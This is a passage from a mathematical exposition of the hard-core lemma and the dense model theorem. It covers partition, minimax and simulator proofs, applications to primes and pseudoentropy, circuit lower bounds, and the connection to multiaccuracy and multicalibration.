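An energy argument again bounds the number of rounds. Let g_P(u, v) be the edge density between the parts that contain u and v. The energy is the mean square density E[g_P²], which lies between 0 and 1. Let c be the tester for S and T, so that |E[c(g - g_P)]| > ε, and let Q be the refined partition. Since S and T are unions of parts of Q, E[cg] = E[cg_Q]. Also, g_Q averages to g_P between any two old parts, so

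E[g_Q²] - E[g_P²] = E[(g_Q - g_P)²] ≥ (E[c(g_Q - g_P)])² > ε².

There are therefore fewer than 1/ε² rounds. Each multiplies the number of parts by at most four, which again gives 2^(2/ε²).

The same method works for any class of Boolean testers. The outputs of k testers divide the inputs into at most 2^k blocks. The approximating function has a separate value for each block, whereas the simulator in the iterative proof is a weighted sum of the testers. This makes the partition method more flexible, but the table of values can be exponentially large. Green, Tao and Ziegler used this method for the dense model theorem, and Reingold and colleagues adapted it to the hard-core lemma.

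### A hard-core set from a partition

Let f be a Boolean function on n bits, F a class of Boolean testers, and k the whole part of 1/(δε²). Reingold and colleagues assume that f is hard for a much larger class than F. Any predictor that works from the outputs of k testers, however complicated the rule that combines them, must be wrong on more than a fraction δ of inputs. They then find a set H of at least δ2^n inputs, including at least (δ/2)2^n with each label, such that for every tester c in F and x drawn uniformly from H,

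Pr[c(x) = f(x)] ≤ max(Pr[f(x) = 1], Pr[f(x) = -1]) + ε.

So no tester beats the better of the two constant predictors on H by more than ε.

The proof starts with the whole domain as one block. At each stage, call an input a *minority input* if its label differs from the majority label in its block. The predictor that outputs the majority label of x's block is wrong exactly on the minority inputs. It uses only the outputs of the testers chosen so far, so by assumption there are more than δ2^n minority inputs.

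Let Y be the union of the blocks with majority label +1, and let Z be the union of the rest. At least one of them contains (δ/2)2^n or more minority inputs, and we take that set as H. H contains at least as many majority inputs, so it has at least (δ/2)2^n inputs of each label and at least δ2^n in total. If no tester beats the constant predictor on H by more than ε, the proof is finished. Otherwise, we take a tester c that does and split every block according to its output.

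The energy is now the average over all inputs x of p(x)², where p(x) is the fraction of inputs with label +1 in the block of x. Suppose H = Y, and look at one of its blocks, where the fraction is p ≥ 1/2. Let c output -1 on a fraction q of the block, and let p' be the fraction of +1 labels there. Switching from the constant +1 to c changes the predictions only on this piece, so it improves the success probability in the block by

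q(1 - 2p') ≤ 2q(p - p').

If the right-hand side is positive, it is the average distance between p and the new fractions in the two pieces, which is at most the standard deviation of those fractions. If it is negative, it is less than the standard deviation, which is never negative. The square of the standard deviation is the rise in energy per input of the block.

Averaged over H, the improvement exceeds ε, so the average standard deviation does too, and the average variance exceeds ε². Since H contains at least a fraction δ of the domain, the total energy rises by more than δε². The energy cannot exceed 1, so the procedure stops after at most 1/(δε²) refinements. This argument averages before squaring because squaring the inequality in each block first, as the printed proof does, fails in blocks where c does much worse than the constant.

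The number of refinements is moderate, but the majority predictor may have to store one label for each of 2^k blocks. The blog post *Impagliazzo Hard-Core Sets via "Finitary Ergodic-Theory"* gives the cost for circuits. To obtain a set that is hard for circuits of size s, we must assume that f is δ-hard for circuits of size

s · poly(1/ε, 1/δ) + exp(poly(1/ε, 1/δ)).

If δ and ε stay fixed, the exponential term does not grow with n, but for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, k is 10,000. If F contains the testers that output single input bits, then n testers determine the whole input and some rule that combines them computes f exactly, so no function on 10,000 or fewer bits can satisfy the assumption. Nisan's proof requires hardness only against majority votes.

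### Recognisable sets and balanced sets

In exchange, the partition proof gives a set H that can be recognised efficiently. An algorithm can decide whether x belongs to H without computing f, by running the chosen testers, finding the block of x, and looking up its majority label. By contrast, Nisan's proof gives no description of its hard-core distribution, and the description from Vadhan and Zheng's rounds refers to f.

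The drawback of the partition proof is that H may be unbalanced. One label may make up as little as a fraction δ/2 of H, so a constant may predict f very well. On Impagliazzo's hard-core sets, both labels are about equally common, since otherwise a constant predictor would beat guessing.

The eight-input example shows the difference. We can take δ = 1/10, because every combination of c1 and c2 is wrong on at least one input in eight. On the whole domain, a constant is right half the time and c1 is right on seven inputs out of eight, so the procedure splits the domain by c1. The blocks are {1, 2, 3, 7, 8} and {4, 5, 6}, and 8 is the only input in the minority on its block. On the first block, c1 and c2 are each right on four inputs out of five, the same as the constant +1, so the procedure stops with H = {1, 2, 3, 7, 8}, even for ε = 0.

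Although c2 is no better than a constant on this set, it still carries information about f. It outputs -1 on input 8, the only member with label -1, and +1 on three of the four members with label +1. Reingold and colleagues therefore also prove a version with a stricter stopping rule. The partition is refined until the testers can hardly distinguish minority from majority inputs within blocks, averaged over blocks weighted by their number of minority inputs. This takes at most 1/(δ²ε²) refinements.

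They construct a balanced hard-core distribution from the final partition. To sample from it, one draws a minority input at random and, with probability 1/2, replaces it with a random majority input from the same block. This distribution is 2δ-dense, and no tester predicts f under it with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. In the example, the stricter rule forces a second split by c2. The only minority input then lies in the block {7, 8}, and the distribution is uniform on that block, as in Nisan's game.

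Here the balanced set is easy to recognise, because 7 and 8 are the only inputs on which c1 and c2 disagree. In general, sampling from the balanced distribution requires knowing which inputs are in the minority, and that depends on f. Reingold and colleagues use a random function to show that this dependence can be unavoidable. Fix δ below 1/2 and, independently for each input x, let f(x) be -1 with probability δ and +1 otherwise. With high probability, no small circuit does noticeably better than the constant +1, so f is about δ-hard.

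Now fix a set that contains a fraction ρ of the domain. By Hoeffding's inequality, its proportion of +1 labels differs from 1 - δ by more than γ with probability at most

2e^(-2γ²ρ2^n).

This probability is small enough for a union bound over all sets recognisable by circuits of size s, provided s log s is well below γ²ρ2^n. Almost certainly, every such set of noticeable density has about the same proportion of +1 labels as the whole domain. For δ = 0.01, the constant function +1 agrees with f on about 99% of each such set. The hard-core lemma still gives a balanced hard-core set for f, but no small circuit can recognise it.

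The conflict remains even if f must be balanced on the whole domain. Let f(x) instead equal the first bit of x with probability 1 - δ and its opposite with probability δ. Both labels are about equally common, but the first bit predicts f with probability close to 1 - δ on every efficiently recognisable set of noticeable density.

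## The dense model theorem

Suppose the only test available on the inputs 1 to 8 is "at most 4?". This test cannot distinguish the set R = {1, 5} from the whole domain, because it accepts half of each. The subset D = {1} makes up half of R. The test can distinguish D from the whole domain, because it accepts all of D, but it cannot distinguish D from M = {1, 2, 3, 4}. M is a *dense model* of D because the test accepts the same fraction of both, and M makes up half of the domain, just as D makes up half of R.

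The dense model theorem states that if a distribution R is pseudorandom and D is δ-dense in R, then D has such a model, a distribution M that is δ-dense in the whole domain and indistinguishable from D. R may be extremely sparse, and D even sparser. As in the hard-core lemma, the hypothesis must cover more tests than the conclusion. R must be pseudorandom against certain combinations of testers, with a smaller error than the one allowed between D and M.

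The proofs mostly establish the contrapositive, that if D has no dense model, then R is not pseudorandom. For example, D = {1} has no 3/4-dense model. Such a model would give each input probability at most 1/6, so inputs 1 to 4 would have total probability at most 2/3, while D passes the test with certainty. D is therefore not 3/4-dense in any pseudorandom R. If D were 3/4-dense in R, then R would give input 1 probability at least 3/4 and pass the test at least that often, while a uniformly random input passes only half the time.

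### Arithmetic progressions in the primes

An arithmetic progression is a sequence of equally spaced numbers, such as the primes 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. Szemerédi proved that every set containing a constant fraction of the integers contains arithmetic progressions of every length. The primes are too sparse for this theorem to apply, since their share of the numbers up to N is about 1/ln N, which tends to zero. The quantitative versions that Impagliazzo and McGuire cite in *Comparing computational entropies below majority* (2020) require a density above roughly 1/log log N, which is much larger than 1/ln N.

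Green and Tao avoided this obstacle by transferring the problem to a dense set. In Reingold and colleagues' outline, which they call slightly imprecise, the proof starts with a pseudorandom set R of integers in which the primes have constant density. The dense model theorem then gives a set M that has constant density among all the integers and is indistinguishable from the primes. By Szemerédi's theorem, M contains a constant fraction of all progressions of any fixed length. But the tests in Green and Tao's class can distinguish a set with that many progressions from a set with none, so the primes must contain progressions of that length too.

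Number theorists usually state the theorem for functions instead of distributions. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues (2018) translate between the two forms in *New Proofs of the Green–Tao–Ziegler Dense Model Theorem*. For sets D and R in a domain X, let ν be |X|/|R| on R and 0 elsewhere, so that its average is 1. Let g equal ν on D and 0 elsewhere, so that its average is the density δ of D in R. The theorem splits g into a sum g1 + g2, where g1 has values between 0 and 1 and the same average as g, and g2 is nearly uncorrelated with every tester. In the example above, g is 4 on input 1, and g1 is 1 on inputs 1 to 4. Then g2 is 3 on input 1 and -1 on inputs 2, 3 and 4, so its values on the inputs that pass the test add up to zero.

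### The minimax proof

Reingold and colleagues based their proof on Nisan's proof of the hard-core lemma, and Gowers independently found essentially the same argument in 2008. Let D be δ-dense in R, and suppose that D has no dense model. Then for every δ-dense M, some tester's averages on D and M differ by at least ε. We may assume that the testers take values between 0 and 1 and that the class contains 1 - c for each tester c, so for every such M, some tester's average is at least ε higher on D than on M.

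A tester that distinguishes D from some M may not distinguish R from the uniform distribution. R is a mixture of D, with weight δ, and a remainder, and the uniform distribution is a mixture of M and another remainder with the same weights. The tester's average is higher on D than on M, but the two remainders might cancel this difference. If M consisted of the inputs on which the tester is highest, the tester would take only low values on the uniform distribution's remainder, which would prevent much of the cancellation. However, the tester was chosen after M, so we cannot choose M this way.

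The minimax theorem avoids this circularity. In a zero-sum game, one player picks a tester c, the other picks a δ-dense M, and the first player's payoff is c's average on D minus its average on M. A mixture of δ-dense distributions is itself δ-dense, so by assumption some tester has payoff at least ε against it. The value of the game is therefore at least ε, so a single mixture of testers, with average output u(x) on input x, has expected payoff at least ε against every δ-dense M.

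Now we can choose M to suit the mixture. Let S be the fraction δ of the domain on which u is highest. The uniform distribution on S is δ-dense, so the average of u is at least ε higher on D than on S. It follows that for some threshold t,

Pr[u(x) ≥ t for x from D] ≥ Pr[u(x) ≥ t - ε/2 for x from S] + ε/2.

The average of u is the area under the curve of Pr[u(x) ≥ t] against t, for t from 0 to 1. If the inequality failed for every t from ε/2 to 1, the area for D would exceed the area for S by less than ε, because the difference in height would contribute less than ε/2 and the shift at most ε/2.

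Let q be the probability on the right, Pr[u(x) ≥ t - ε/2] for x from S. Since q must be below 1, u is below t - ε/2 somewhere in S, and therefore everywhere outside S, because S contains the inputs on which u is highest. So for uniformly random x, u(x) is at least t - ε/2 with probability exactly δq. For x from R, u(x) is at least the higher threshold t with probability at least δ(q + ε/2), because D is δ-dense in R. The mixture therefore gives a test that distinguishes R from the uniform distribution with advantage at least εδ/2.

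The example with δ = 3/4 has only one test, so u is 1 on inputs 1 to 4 and 0 elsewhere. S consists of inputs 1 to 4 and two others, so ε = 1/3 and q = 2/3. A uniformly random input reaches the threshold with probability δq = 1/2, and an input from R does so with probability at least 3/4.

The last step replaces u with the average L of a list of k testers drawn from the mixture. The gap between the two thresholds leaves room for the approximation error. We test whether L(x) ≥ t - ε/4. This test can go wrong only if L is more than ε/4 too low on an input from R or more than ε/4 too high on a uniformly random input. By Hoeffding's inequality, each has probability at most e^(-kε²/8), averaged over the choice of list. If

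k ≥ 8 ln(8/(εδ))/ε²,

then for some list the two probabilities add up to at most εδ/4. The test then still has an advantage of at least εδ/4, so R is not pseudorandom.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the list has 7,190 testers. If R is pseudorandom with an error below 0.00025 for every threshold test on 7,190 testers, then D has a 0.01-dense model that no single tester distinguishes from D with advantage 0.1 or more. When the testers are circuits of size s, R must be pseudorandom against circuits roughly 7,200 times as large.

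The error allowed for R cannot be much larger. Impagliazzo and McGuire describe a counterexample due to Jiapeng Zhang. Let S contain a fraction δ of the domain, remove a fraction ε of S, and let D be uniform on what is left. The test for membership in this smaller set always accepts D, but it accepts any δ-dense distribution with probability at most 1 - ε. Let R be D with probability δ and a uniformly random input from outside S otherwise. R differs from the uniform distribution only in how it spreads the probability δ within S, so no test of any complexity distinguishes the two with advantage above εδ. For example, on the inputs 1 to 8, take S = {1, 2, 3, 4} and D uniform on {1, 2, 3}. Then δ = 1/2, ε = 1/4, and every test's averages on R and the uniform distribution differ by at most 1/8.

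Impagliazzo and McGuire also report lower bounds on two other quantities. The first is the number of queries, meaning how many testers the combined test uses. They state the theorem with on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² queries, slightly fewer than in the minimax proof, and credit Zhang with a tight lower bound and a boosting proof that uses the optimal number. The second is the amount of advice, or extra information, that a proof needs to specify the combined test.

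### Products instead of thresholds

R must meet much stricter requirements in the original partition proofs by Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler. Reingold and colleagues restate Tao and Ziegler's general theorem and extract from its proof a second version for testers that take only the values 0 and 1.

| Version | Tests that R must pass | Error allowed for R | Density of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Ziegler, general | Products of poly(1/ε, 1/δ) testers | exp(-poly(1/ε, 1/δ)) | δ/2 |
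| Tao and Ziegler, 0-1 testers | Any function of poly(1/ε, 1/δ) testers | Polynomial in εδ | δ/4 |
| Reingold and colleagues | Thresholds on sums of O(log(1/(εδ))/ε²) testers | On the order of εδ | δ |

The arbitrary function in the second version may need a circuit of exponential size, as in the partition proof of the hard-core lemma, while a threshold on k testers needs only about k extra gates.

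The minimax argument also gives a simpler proof of the general version with products. The proof approximates the threshold by a polynomial in u whose degree is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. This polynomial distinguishes R from the uniform distribution, so some power u^j does too. That power is the average product of j testers drawn independently from the mixture, so some such product has at least the same advantage. The polynomial's coefficients may be exponentially large, so u^j may have only an exponentially small fraction of the polynomial's advantage. Gowers replaces the threshold with max(0, u(x) - t), which is continuous, so he does not need a gap between two thresholds.

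An exponential loss is acceptable when ε and δ stay fixed as the domain grows, because the error allowed for R is then also constant. In cryptography, ε typically shrinks as the inputs get longer, so the error allowed for R quickly becomes unrealistically small.

Products can also be an advantage. Edge-counting testers like those in the weak regularity lemma are closed under products, because the product of the tester for vertex sets S and T with the tester for S' and T' is the tester for S ∩ S' and T ∩ T'. Reingold and colleagues use this to prove a dense model theorem for graphs. Let G be a possibly sparse graph whose edges are spread almost evenly over all cuts, as in a good expander, and let H contain a fraction δ of G's edges. Then there is a dense graph H' such that, for every cut, H and H' have nearly the same fraction of their edges across it. Applying Szemerédi's regularity lemma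 to H' gives a partition that is also regular for H, with regularity measured relative to H's density. Yoshiharu Kohayakawa and Vojtěch Rödl had already proved regularity lemmas for such sparse graphs, but this argument derives them from the dense case.

### Building the model from a simulator

The minimax proof ends in a contradiction and says nothing about what M looks like. Trevisan and colleagues construct M explicitly with their simulator theorem. They take R as the distribution on inputs and simulate the function

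g(x) = δ · Pr[D = x]/Pr[R = x].

This lies between 0 and 1 because D is δ-dense in R. Its average over R is δ. Let h be a simulator for g with error at most γ and the same average over R.

The function g matters only on inputs that R can produce, but h is defined on the whole domain because it is a short formula in the outputs of testers. M gives each input x a probability proportional to h(x). In the opening example, g is 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 5. The test "at most 4?" agrees with g on both inputs, so it can serve as h. Over the whole domain, this test is 1 only on inputs 1 to 4, so M is uniform on those inputs.

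To compare D with M, write E_R for an average over R and E_U for an average over the whole domain. Then

δE[c(D)] = E_R[cg] ≈ E_R[ch] ≈ E_U[ch] ≈ δE[c(M)].

The first approximation holds because h simulates g. The second requires R to be pseudorandom for the product ch, which is only moderately more complex than the testers. The third holds because the average of h over the domain is close to its average over R, which is δ. If R is pseudorandom with error γ, each approximation adds an error of at most γ, so the averages of c on D and M differ by at most 3γ/δ. M has density at least δ - γ.

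For a final error of ε, we need γ = εδ/3, so the iterative construction of h may use on the order of 1/(εδ)² testers. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is millions of testers, while the minimax proof uses 7,190. But the iterative construction lets us compute h(x) for any input and use it to sample from M efficiently. The partition proofs of Green, Tao and Ziegler also define M explicitly, but the complexity of M is then exponential in 1/ε.

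### Finding the model in a hard-core measure

Trevisan and colleagues credit Impagliazzo with a third proof, which derives the theorem from the strong form of the hard-core lemma, in which the hard-core measure has density 2δ. Impagliazzo and McGuire (2019) write out his reduction in *Dense model theorems require majority*. It turns the difference between D and the uniform distribution into a function that is hard to predict.

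With probability ρ = δ/(1 + δ), draw x from D and label it +1. Otherwise, draw x uniformly from the domain and label it -1. A tester has to predict the label from x alone. If it outputs +1 with probability a on D and b on the uniform distribution, it is right with probability

ρa + (1 - ρ)(1 - b) = (1 + δa - b)/(1 + δ).

Since D is δ-dense in R, the tester outputs +1 on R with probability at least δa. If R is pseudorandom, δa exceeds b at most slightly, so the tester is right with probability at most slightly above 1/(1 + δ) = 1 - ρ. Always guessing -1 does equally well, so the label is almost ρ-hard.

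The strong hard-core lemma gives a measure of density about 2ρ on which no tester does much better than guessing. The two labels must have nearly equal weight in this measure, about ρ each, since otherwise a constant tester would do much better than guessing. The examples labelled +1 have total probability only ρ, so the measure includes almost all of D. The examples labelled -1 in the measure make up a fraction of about ρ/(1 - ρ) = δ of the uniform distribution, and they form the dense model M. A tester that could distinguish D from M would predict the labels on the hard-core measure.

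For D = {1} and δ = 1/2, ρ is 1/3. The test "at most 4?" and the constant -1 each predict the label correctly with probability 2/3. The hard-core measure keeps only input 1 with label +1 and inputs 1 to 4 with label -1. Its density is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the inputs with label -1 form the same model M as before.

Nisan's version of the lemma guarantees only half this density, so the hard-core measure might include only half of D. Even with the right density, this route gives an explicit M only if the proof of the hard-core lemma gives an explicit measure.

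### Pseudoentropy and biased seeds

A distribution on n-bit strings has *pseudoentropy* at least k if it is indistinguishable from some distribution with min-entropy at least k. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby introduced the notion, originally with Shannon entropy in place of min-entropy. Because density δ corresponds to min-entropy n - log(1/δ), having a δ-dense model is the same as having pseudoentropy at least n - log(1/δ). The dense model theorem therefore implies that any distribution that is δ-dense in a pseudorandom distribution has this much pseudoentropy.

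The converse is easy to prove. If M is a δ-dense model of D with error ε, the uniform distribution is a mixture that draws from M with probability δ and from some distribution N otherwise. Let R be the same mixture with D in place of M. Then D is δ-dense in R, and every tester's averages on R and the uniform distribution differ by at most εδ. Reingold and colleagues state only the weaker bound ε/δ. With the stronger bound, density in a pseudorandom distribution is equivalent to high pseudoentropy, apart from a constant factor in the error and the larger class of tests.

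One application is to pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose a generator G turns m-bit seeds into n-bit strings, but an adversary has biased the seed, and we know only that its min-entropy is at least m - t. The output may no longer be pseudorandom. For example, an adversary who keeps only seeds whose output begins with t zeros typically removes about t bits of min-entropy, and a simple test can then distinguish the output from a random string.

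The dense model theorem limits how much pseudoentropy the output loses when the seed is biased. The biased seed is 2^(-t)-dense in the uniform seed, and applying G to both preserves this relation, so the output on the biased seed is 2^(-t)-dense in a pseudorandom distribution. By the theorem, its pseudoentropy is at least n - t. For example, if a generator expands 256 bits into a million and its seed has lost 10 bits of min-entropy, the output loses at most 10 bits of pseudoentropy. A randomness extractor, which turns any distribution of sufficient min-entropy into a nearly uniform one, can then convert the output into a pseudorandom string.

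However, the generator has to be stronger to begin with. For t = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bounds above require it to withstand circuits about 1.1 million times larger than the final testers, with an error below 2.5 in a million. The theorem is useful only if 2^(-t) is well above the generator's error. If that error is 1/poly(n), t can be at most on the order of log n. For larger t, the output on a biased seed may be constant. For the same reason, the characterisation covers only pseudoentropy very close to n and does not apply to distributions with pseudoentropy n/2.

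Reingold and colleagues also prove a version for ordinary programs instead of circuits. The minimax argument gives a mixture of testers, and in general only a circuit can have a suitable list of these testers built in. Following an idea of Boaz Barak, Ronen Shaltiel and Avi Wigderson, they let the model depend on the length ℓ of the tester's program. There are only about 2^ℓ programs of that length, so a single program can store all of them with their approximate probabilities and compute the mixture's average output. If ε is constant and ℓ grows slowly enough with n, this program is still short and fast enough to contradict the pseudorandomness of R.

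### Classes that cannot compute majority

For general circuits, computing the thresholds in the minimax proof requires only somewhat larger circuits. Some natural classes, however, cannot compute them. In a constant-depth circuit, gates may have any number of inputs, but the number of layers is fixed. Håstad proved that a circuit with d layers needs size exponential in n^(1/(d-1)), up to a constant factor in the exponent, to compute the majority of n bits. Impagliazzo and McGuire show that the dense model theorem is false for constant-depth circuits of limited size.

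Their counterexample relies on the fact that the bits of a dense distribution are almost unbiased on average. Suppose M is δ-dense in the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, and let its i-th bit be 1 with probability 1/2 + β_i. The Shannon entropy of M is at least its min-entropy, n - log(1/δ), and at most the sum of the entropies of its bits. Since the i-th bit has entropy at most 1 - (2/ln 2)β_i², the average size of β_i is at most

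√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For δ = 0.01 and a million bits, this is about 0.0015. A distribution in which every bit is noticeably biased towards 0 therefore has no dense model, even for testers that read a single bit.

Impagliazzo and McGuire hide such a bias inside a pseudorandom distribution by letting many positions share a coin. Assign a million positions at random to 400 buckets, toss one fair coin per bucket, and give every position its bucket's result. A tester that reads five positions gets five independent fair bits unless two of them share a bucket, which happens with probability at most 2.5%. Let D be the same distribution, conditioned on at most 177 of the 400 coins showing 1. This event has probability just over 1%, so D is 0.01-dense in the original distribution. Yet every bit of D is 1 with probability at most 44.25%, a bias far too large for a 0.01-dense model.

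This works against testers that read only a few bits. To extend it to constant-depth circuits, Impagliazzo and McGuire replace most positions with fresh fair coins. By a result known as the switching lemma, fixing most inputs of such a circuit at random usually reduces it to a decision tree that reads only a few of the remaining bits. The fresh coins weaken the bias, but it remains too large for a dense model if n is large enough. When δ is constant and the error allowed for R is εδ, the theorem fails for circuits of d layers up to a size of roughly

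exp((1/√ε)^(1/(d-1))),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The minimax proof uses even less than density in a pseudorandom distribution. R appears only in the step from D to the uniform distribution, so it would be enough to assume that

δE[c(D)] ≤ E[c(x)] + ε'

for every combined test c, with x uniformly random. Impagliazzo and McGuire call this property *pseudodensity*. A distribution with a dense model is always dense in a pseudorandom one, and a distribution that is dense in a pseudorandom one is always pseudodense. If the class can compute majorities of its own members, the theorem makes all three properties equivalent, up to changes in the parameters.

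For constant-depth circuits, pseudodensity is strictly weaker than density in a pseudorandom distribution. A counterexample is a string of n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2 - α, where α is on the order of √(ε/δ). Constant-depth circuits of limited size cannot refute its pseudodensity. But they can compute the exclusive-or of any two bits, and a distribution that passes all of those tests rarely produces a string with far fewer than n/2 ones. The biased string has at most about (1/2 - α)n ones half of the time, which is too often for it to be δ-dense in such a distribution. Impagliazzo and McGuire prove a similar separation for testers that are low-degree polynomials over a finite field.

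Impagliazzo and McGuire also show that such a failure occurs for every class that is too weak to help compute majority. If a tester c refutes the pseudodensity of the biased coins, it can be used to distinguish m-bit strings in which half of the bits are ones from those in which a fraction 1/2 - α are ones. Sampling bits at random with replacement gives a uniformly random string in the first case and a string of biased coins in the second. Since c accepts the biased coins much more often, running it on repeated fresh samples distinguishes the two cases. Building on work by Shaltiel and Emanuele Viola, Impagliazzo and McGuire turn this test into a small constant-depth circuit that uses c as a gate and computes majority on about √(δ/ε) bits. If no such circuit exists for any tester in a class, the biased coins are pseudodense for that class but have no dense model.

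Earlier work had shown that certain black-box proofs of hardness amplification must compute majority, but left open whether another kind of proof could avoid this. The dense model theorem is itself false for these classes, so no kind of proof can establish it. By Impagliazzo's reduction, the strong hard-core lemma also fails for them.

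## Recovering the hard-core lemma from a simulator, and what calibration adds

The simulator theorem gives another proof of the hard-core lemma, with a formula for the measure. Trevisan and colleagues weight each input by how far the simulator's value is from the function's true value. Their measure has density δ, and reaching Holenstein's 2δ requires a simulator that is also calibrated.

### Weighting inputs by the simulator's error

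Let f have values -1 and +1, and let h be a simulator for f with values between -1 and 1, so that h(x) is the mean of a random label. The weight of x is

μ(x) = |f(x) - h(x)|/2,

which is the probability that this random label differs from f(x).

Mild hardness makes the weights large on average. Pick a threshold t at random between -1 and 1, and predict +1 if h(x) ≥ t and -1 otherwise. On a fixed input x, the prediction is +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2, so it is wrong with probability μ(x). The average error rate over all thresholds is therefore E[μ]. If E[μ] were below δ, some fixed threshold would give a predictor that is wrong on less than a fraction δ of inputs. That predictor needs a circuit only slightly larger than h's, so it would contradict the hardness of f. (The 2009 proof equates this average with the probability that the prediction is right, which is a misprint.)

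Indistinguishability makes the measure hard-core. Since f(x) is -1 or +1 and h(x) lies between them, f(x) - h(x) has the same sign as f(x), and so

μ(x)f(x) = (f(x) - h(x))/2.

If h simulates f with error γ, then E[μ(x)c(x)f(x)] is at most γ/2 for every tester c. For x drawn with probability proportional to μ(x), this gives

Pr[c(x) = f(x)] = 1/2 + E[μ(x)c(x)f(x)]/(2E[μ]) ≤ 1/2 + γ/(4δ).

Setting γ = 4εδ makes the margin ε. The iterative construction then uses at most 1/(16ε²δ²) testers, which is 62,500 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Vadhan and Zheng's algorithm uses far fewer, 664 up to a constant factor. But the proof from a simulator needs no game or majority vote, because the simulator replaces both.

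### Why the density is only δ

If every value of h is -1 or +1, the measure is the set of inputs on which h is wrong, and each tester is right on about half of them. The set may cover only a fraction δ of the domain. To double it, we would have to add as many inputs on which h is right, but a tester might do very well on the added inputs, and we cannot tell from indistinguishability alone which ones are safe to add.

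In the eight-input example, the simulator that equals f on inputs 1 to 6 and is 0 on 7 and 8 gives weight 1/2 to each of 7 and 8. The density is 1/8, and doubling both weights brings it to 1/4. In other cases we may not be able to double every weight, because no weight may exceed 1.

For example, suppose 10,000 inputs are divided into three blocks and every tester is constant on each block. The simulator gives each input the average of f over its block.

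| Inputs in the block | Labels | h | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 of each | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 99 are +1, one is -1 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| 9,700 | all +1 | 1 | 0 |

Any rule that depends only on the block is wrong on at least 101 inputs, so δ is 0.0101. The total weight is 101.98, a density of about 0.0102. The single input labelled -1 in the second block already has weight 0.99, so we can't double every weight. We could still double the weights in the first block alone, because the simulator's errors cancel within that block. Doing so requires a stronger property than indistinguishability over the whole domain.

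### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The stronger property comes from research on algorithmic fairness. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum studied predictors that estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a person will repay a loan. Their testers pick out groups of people that may overlap.

A predictor h is *ε-multiaccurate* for f if it is ε-indistinguishable from f, meaning |E[c(x)(f(x) - h(x))]| ≤ ε for every c in F. Simulators and multiaccurate predictors are therefore the same objects. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every value v, the average of f over the inputs with h(x) = v is v. It is *ε-multicalibrated* if

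|E[c(x)(f(x) - h(x)) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε for every c in F and every value v of h.

For loans, multiaccuracy means that the average prediction in each group is close to the group's repayment rate. Multicalibration requires each prediction to be close to the repayment rate among the members of the group who received it. If F contains the constant 1, a multicalibrated predictor is also calibrated to within ε. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrated predictors of low complexity exist, but their theorem exempts values v that the predictor h takes on very few inputs.

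In the eight-input example, the earlier simulator h, which is wrong only on inputs 7 and 8, is perfectly multiaccurate because its two errors cancel. But h is +1 on inputs 1, 2, 3 and 8, where f averages 1/2. Tester c1 is +1 on all four, so the conditional expectation for c1 and v = +1 is -1/2. Therefore h is not multicalibrated for any ε below 1/2. The simulator that is 0 on 7 and 8 is both multiaccurate and multicalibrated with ε = 0.

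Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan report that, for graphs, multiaccuracy corresponds to weak regularity, multicalibration to a notion between weak regularity and Szemerédi regularity, and a strict form of multicalibration to Szemerédi regularity.

### Balancing labels among equal predictions

Suppose h is calibrated, and consider the inputs on which it takes the value v. A fraction (1 - |v|)/2 of them have the less common label. We give each of these minority inputs weight 1 and each of the others weight (1 - |v|)/(1 + |v|). The two labels then have equal total weight, and the average weight is 1 - |v|, twice the minority's share. The formula for both labels is

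μ*(x) = (1 - f(x)h(x))/(1 + |h(x)|).

Since |f(x) - h(x)| = 1 - f(x)h(x), this weight is the earlier one multiplied by 2/(1 + |h(x)|). It is double the earlier weight where h is 0 and equal to it where h is -1 or +1. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the total weight rises from 101.98 to 202, so the density is exactly 2δ.

If h is calibrated and f is δ-hard for a class that contains the sign of h, the density is at least 2δ. The sign of h is wrong exactly on the minority inputs (where h is 0, either label can count as the minority), so by hardness these inputs make up at least a fraction δ of the domain. The balanced distribution that Reingold and colleagues built from a partition uses the same weights, but their partition could have exponential complexity.

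Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan do this balancing with a multicalibrated predictor h and obtain a hard-core set inside each piece of a partition. The pieces are the sets on which h is constant, and there are on the order of 1/ε of them. Let b be the share of the less common label in a piece. If the piece is large enough, it contains a set that makes up at least a fraction 2b of the piece and on which no tester guesses the label correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε/b.

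This theorem does not assume that f is hard. If f is easy, it is nearly constant on most of the pieces, so b is small there, and either the hard-core sets are small or the bound ε/b is useless. If f is δ-hard, b averages at least δ over the domain. Otherwise a circuit could find the piece that contains x, output its majority label, and err on less than a δ fraction of inputs. Joining the sets from all the pieces then gives a hard-core measure of density 2δ. In the eight-input example, the pieces are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. Only {7, 8} contains both labels, and its hard-core set is the whole piece.

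### How much calibration is enough

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the proof using multicalibration requires f to be hard for combinations of about 1/(ε^12 δ^6) testers. It disputes the bound of 1/(ε²δ²) stated in the earlier paper, but reaches the same bound with conditions on h that are weaker than multicalibration. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two figures are 10^24 and 10^6.

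Two calculations show what the balanced measure actually requires. Multiplying μ* by f gives

μ*(x)f(x) = (f(x) - h(x))/(1 + |h(x)|),

so μ* is hard-core if this quantity is nearly uncorrelated with every tester. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues call the condition *weighted multiaccuracy*. It counts errors more heavily where h is close to 0.

The other requirement concerns density. For every predictor h, calibrated or not,

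E[μ*] = 2 Pr[sign(h(x)) ≠ f(x)] + E[sign(h(x))(f(x) - h(x))/(1 + |h(x)|)].

The first term is at least 2δ if f is hard enough. Calibration makes the second term, an average, equal to zero. Gopalan and colleagues observe that it is enough for this average not to be far below zero, so h can be badly calibrated in other ways.

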